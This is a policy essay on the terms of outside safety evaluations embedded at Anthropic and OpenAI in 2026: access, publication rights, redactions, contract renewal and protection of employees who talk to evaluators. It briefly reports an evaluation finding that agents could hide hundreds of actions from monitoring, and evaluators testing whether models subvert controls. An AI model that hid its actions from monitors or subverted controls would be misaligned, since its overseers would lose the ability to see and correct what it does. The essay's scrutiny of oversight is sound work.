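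Evaluators may learn little from the right person if that person is afraid to talk. Private interviews help, and so does a rule that evaluators need not tell managers who said what. OpenAI's terms make confidentiality difficult. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, and asking OpenAI for confirmation may reveal who mentioned it. The requirement is still sensible in one respect, because employees can be mistaken and Apollo shouldn't publish office gossip as fact.

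OpenAI's grounds for rejecting members of Transluce's team are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. All three are reasonable, but a company could use any of them to keep out a researcher it finds troublesome. An agreement could prevent most abuse by requiring the company to give written reasons for each refusal and letting the evaluator publish the number of refusals.

### How the agreements compare with the September pledges

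METR's arrangement delivers most of what Amodei pledged, apart from the excluded material. METR can report on Anthropic's practices and incidents as well as its models. But six people working for one nonprofit are a small start, and Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access.

OpenAI's agreements don't provide the access that Altman pledged. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which may matter more than the missing Slack account. Apollo could find that OpenAI's models behave well and still not notice that managers had skipped a required review.

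The table gives the main terms as they stood in late November 2026.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access close to an employee's | No approval needed; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model tests and safeguards | Early stage, less than METR's | Early stage, less freedom than METR |
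| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Selected versions of the model, test results and monitoring records | METR publishes after OpenAI's redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls | Six people for four months, with approved interviewees | Two reports; restrictions on what employees said |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models | One report; no results on models used only internally |
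| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, studied from inside the model | "Deep access", without details | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

### What evaluators can publish

In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open by the time it announced its agreement with METR. Another person, who knew about past dealings between evaluators and developers, told Reuters that this is often a problem because information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be essential for judging a model's risks.

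The November agreements are still an improvement on earlier practice. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which was comparing companies' safety practices, that evaluators needed its approval to publish results from pre-release tests. OpenAI published excerpts from the evaluators' reports and had the final say over what went into its system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. Readers of a system card therefore couldn't tell whether an evaluator had raised a serious objection.

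Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the restrictive terms that METR and Redwood Research accepted in August 2026 for a pilot review of how OpenAI monitors its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They couldn't independently disclose what it had removed, so readers had no way to know whether the evaluators and OpenAI had behaved properly.

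Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about its risks, incidents or practices, and can redact only narrow categories of information. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can tell readers if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

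These rights to complain are valuable because a company that redacts too much risks embarrassment. But they work only if readers trust the evaluator's description of what is missing. METR's November report on Anthropic was an early test. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive was calling for a slowdown and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR was able to publish the finding, but Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

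Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

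McCandlish may be right, but his argument helps Anthropic's business as much as it helps public safety, and Anthropic decided the matter. Judges handle similar disputes by reading the secret document privately and ruling on whether it should stay secret. A government institute with secure facilities could do the same for AI reports. The company would make its case for each redaction, the evaluator would respond, and someone who works for neither would decide. This would probably take only a few days, and no trade secret would have to leave the facility.

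OpenAI has a partial version of this. Transluce will send its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can also bring it disputes about redactions. The committee can halt a release, so a finding could still have an effect if it were kept secret. But the committee's members are OpenAI's own overseers, so they can't give the public the assurance that an independent body could.

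The ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally is harder to defend. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and the case for outside accountability is strongest for internal use. OpenAI could reasonably ask for a delay, or for Transluce to leave out details that would help a competitor. Under a complete ban, Transluce can tell only OpenAI and its committee if it finds something alarming in an internal model.

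Companies can also keep evidence from readers without redacting an evaluator's report. *METR's Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR saw some of this evidence but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. An agreement should let evaluators say what is missing from the company's publications as well as from their own reports.

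### Ending the contract, and punishing people who helped

Short contracts let a company drop a critic quietly by not renewing. Transluce's pilot was due to start in early December and last six weeks, so it should end in mid-January. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a longer assessment in early 2027, but they haven't agreed on the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating for broader access while it decides how critical its report on the pilot should be. That timing gives it a reason to soften the report, though it may not do so.

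Starting with short pilots is reasonable, because neither side knows yet what works. The company could reduce the pressure on the evaluator to write a favorable report by committing to the next assessment before it sees the first one. For longer arrangements, a fixed term of two or three years would help, with early dismissal only for serious faults such as leaking secrets. If the company still wanted to end the work early, it would have to publish its reasons and let the evaluator reply.

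Companies can also pressure evaluators by punishing employees who talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers two days after its president signed the White House Accord (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). The researchers deny having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Jasmine Wang's account by itself has little to do with evaluators. She says that she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could see because of an error by OpenAI's IT department, and reported it within minutes.

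Outsiders can't tell who is right. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers and sympathise with the researchers, but they are right that OpenAI has published no further evidence that the three mishandled sensitive information. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets. Yet even if all three dismissals were justified, other employees may have concluded that talking to an evaluator could get them fired.

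All three researchers have since described OpenAI's November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni recalled outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access that Altman had supposedly already promised. The three have an obvious grievance against the company, but they also saw these negotiations from the inside.

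California's 2025 transparency law protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company, but it doesn't mention private evaluators. A developer could fill this gap by stating in writing what employees may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish them for it. It could also agree to have an outside lawyer check its reasons before it dismisses anyone who has recently worked with an evaluator. This would protect the company too, because people would be more likely to believe its claim that a dismissal had nothing to do with safety.

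### What must follow a bad finding

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on the company's decisions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to delay a model if an outside evaluator objects to it.

A critical review in May shows what usually happens instead. METR (2026) examined what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI speeding up its own development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusions. METR thought the staff survey was particularly weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and Anthropic's wording. METR later updated its review. Scientists criticise one another's work in the same way, and such criticism can improve a company's reasoning. But Anthropic didn't have to change a model, or pause anything until it had a better argument.

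Companies often fix specific technical faults. METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI uncovered a trick that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. An agreement should give evaluators the right to test again, since a patch may stop one version of an attack and miss another.

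For larger problems, the company could agree beforehand on how it would respond to each finding. Apollo's four claims would suit this approach well. OpenAI could promise, for example, to restrict internal use of its models if Apollo finds them trying to subvert controls there, and to keep the restrictions until a second evaluator has checked the repairs. It would make this promise before knowing the result, when it had less reason to argue that the failure wasn't serious. For findings that don't fit any rule made in advance, the company could at least be required to publish a reply within, say, 30 days, explaining what it will change and why it rejects any of the advice.

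If a bad report could automatically stop a release worth billions, the company would fight harder over access, wording and the choice of evaluator. An evaluator might also hesitate to report a worrying but uncertain result. The stronger the consequences of a report, the more the evaluator needs secure funding, a fixed term and appointment by an outside body.

### The comparison with bank examiners

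Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently at the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time just keeping up with the volume of documents an employee has to read.

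Krell is right about the numbers. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. Even that many examiners did not recognise the danger of positions held by traders in the bank's London office in time, and the traders lost about $6 billion on them that year.

The examiners differ from METR more in their powers than in their numbers. Like the inspectors at nuclear plants, they work for a regulator that the company can't turn away and that can order it to fix a serious problem, whereas nobody has to obey what METR writes.

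These powers help only if overseers use them firmly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. For AI, this is a reason to set a deadline for fixing every serious finding and say who must act if the company misses it.

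METR does have one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings. Most of what examiners find is confidential under US law, largely to avoid frightening depositors, so Silicon Valley Bank's customers couldn't read those 31 warnings. For people who can't vote on a safety decision or sue over it, a public report with no legal force may be more useful than a secret one that a regulator ignores.

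### Why the companies want limits

The companies' most convincing worry, which Reuters reports, is that evaluators will carry secrets to a competitor. METR, for example, has people inside Anthropic and is also studying OpenAI's largest training run. Even without stealing a file, a researcher who has seen one company's mistake might pass on what they learned by asking a better question at the other.

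That is a good reason to control what evaluators do with information, but a weaker reason to hide it from them. In this summer's pilot, researchers from METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site. METR could also keep separate teams for the two companies, and individual evaluators could agree not to work for a competitor for a year. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A company that takes these precautions and still withholds information should have to explain why they aren't enough.

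Security also matters because evaluators may learn how to defeat a model's safeguards. According to METR's list of its work, it published its approach to protecting confidential information in February, and in March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had to trust that person with knowledge a criminal would value. This is a reason for careful background checks and for giving the company time to make repairs before publication, but not for keeping the existence of a weakness secret after it has been fixed.

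OpenAI's other defence is that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Nobody has settled on a standard, but OpenAI had several detailed proposals to draw on before it announced its terms in November. Mowshowitz is still right to welcome an agreement that no law required.

### Proposed standards

METR published a proposal on October 14, the day before Anthropic announced their agreement. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR would benefit from these terms, but they would help any competent evaluator do the job.

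Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to this proposal. OpenAI's agreements do fairly well on openness about limits, since Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and Apollo can say when OpenAI won't confirm something an employee told Apollo. The OpenAI agreements fall short on interviews and on access to the wider company.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If every evaluator described its access, independence and freedom to publish in the same format, readers could compare a visit to OpenAI with one to Anthropic without piecing the terms together from announcements. But reporting the terms would not fix bad ones, such as letting the company choose every interviewee.

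*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and accept much of what the company tells them without verifying it. At higher levels, they have more access, spend more time and verify more themselves. AAL-4 would involve continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors. The paper suggests that all frontier developers begin with AAL-1, and that those furthest ahead aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

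OpenAI's pilots look closest to AAL-1, because they are short and OpenAI controls much of the evidence. METR's work at Anthropic could reach AAL-2 if the six evaluators can follow problems across the company and check what staff tell them. Neither arrangement is near AAL-4, since office space and laptops might not be enough for METR to catch a developer determined to game the review.

These levels could make developers' marketing more honest, because it would be easy to correct a developer that called an AAL-1 review a full audit. The body that licenses evaluators would be better placed to assign the level than the evaluator or the company, since a company would prefer evaluators who rated their own access generously.

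### Questions to ask about any agreement

Someone reading a new announcement can use these questions to find the terms that matter most:

1. Who pays, what else does the evaluator receive, and could a bad report cost it any of this?
2. Can the evaluator choose its own staff, subjects and interviewees, and speak to employees in private?
3. Does its access cover training and internal use, or only finished models?
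4. Can it publish without approval, and say what the company refused to show or made it remove?
5. Who settles a dispute over a redaction?
6. When does the agreement end, and does the company decide on renewal after seeing the findings?
7. What protects employees who give the evaluator unwelcome information?
8. Who has to respond to a serious finding, by when, and who checks the repair?
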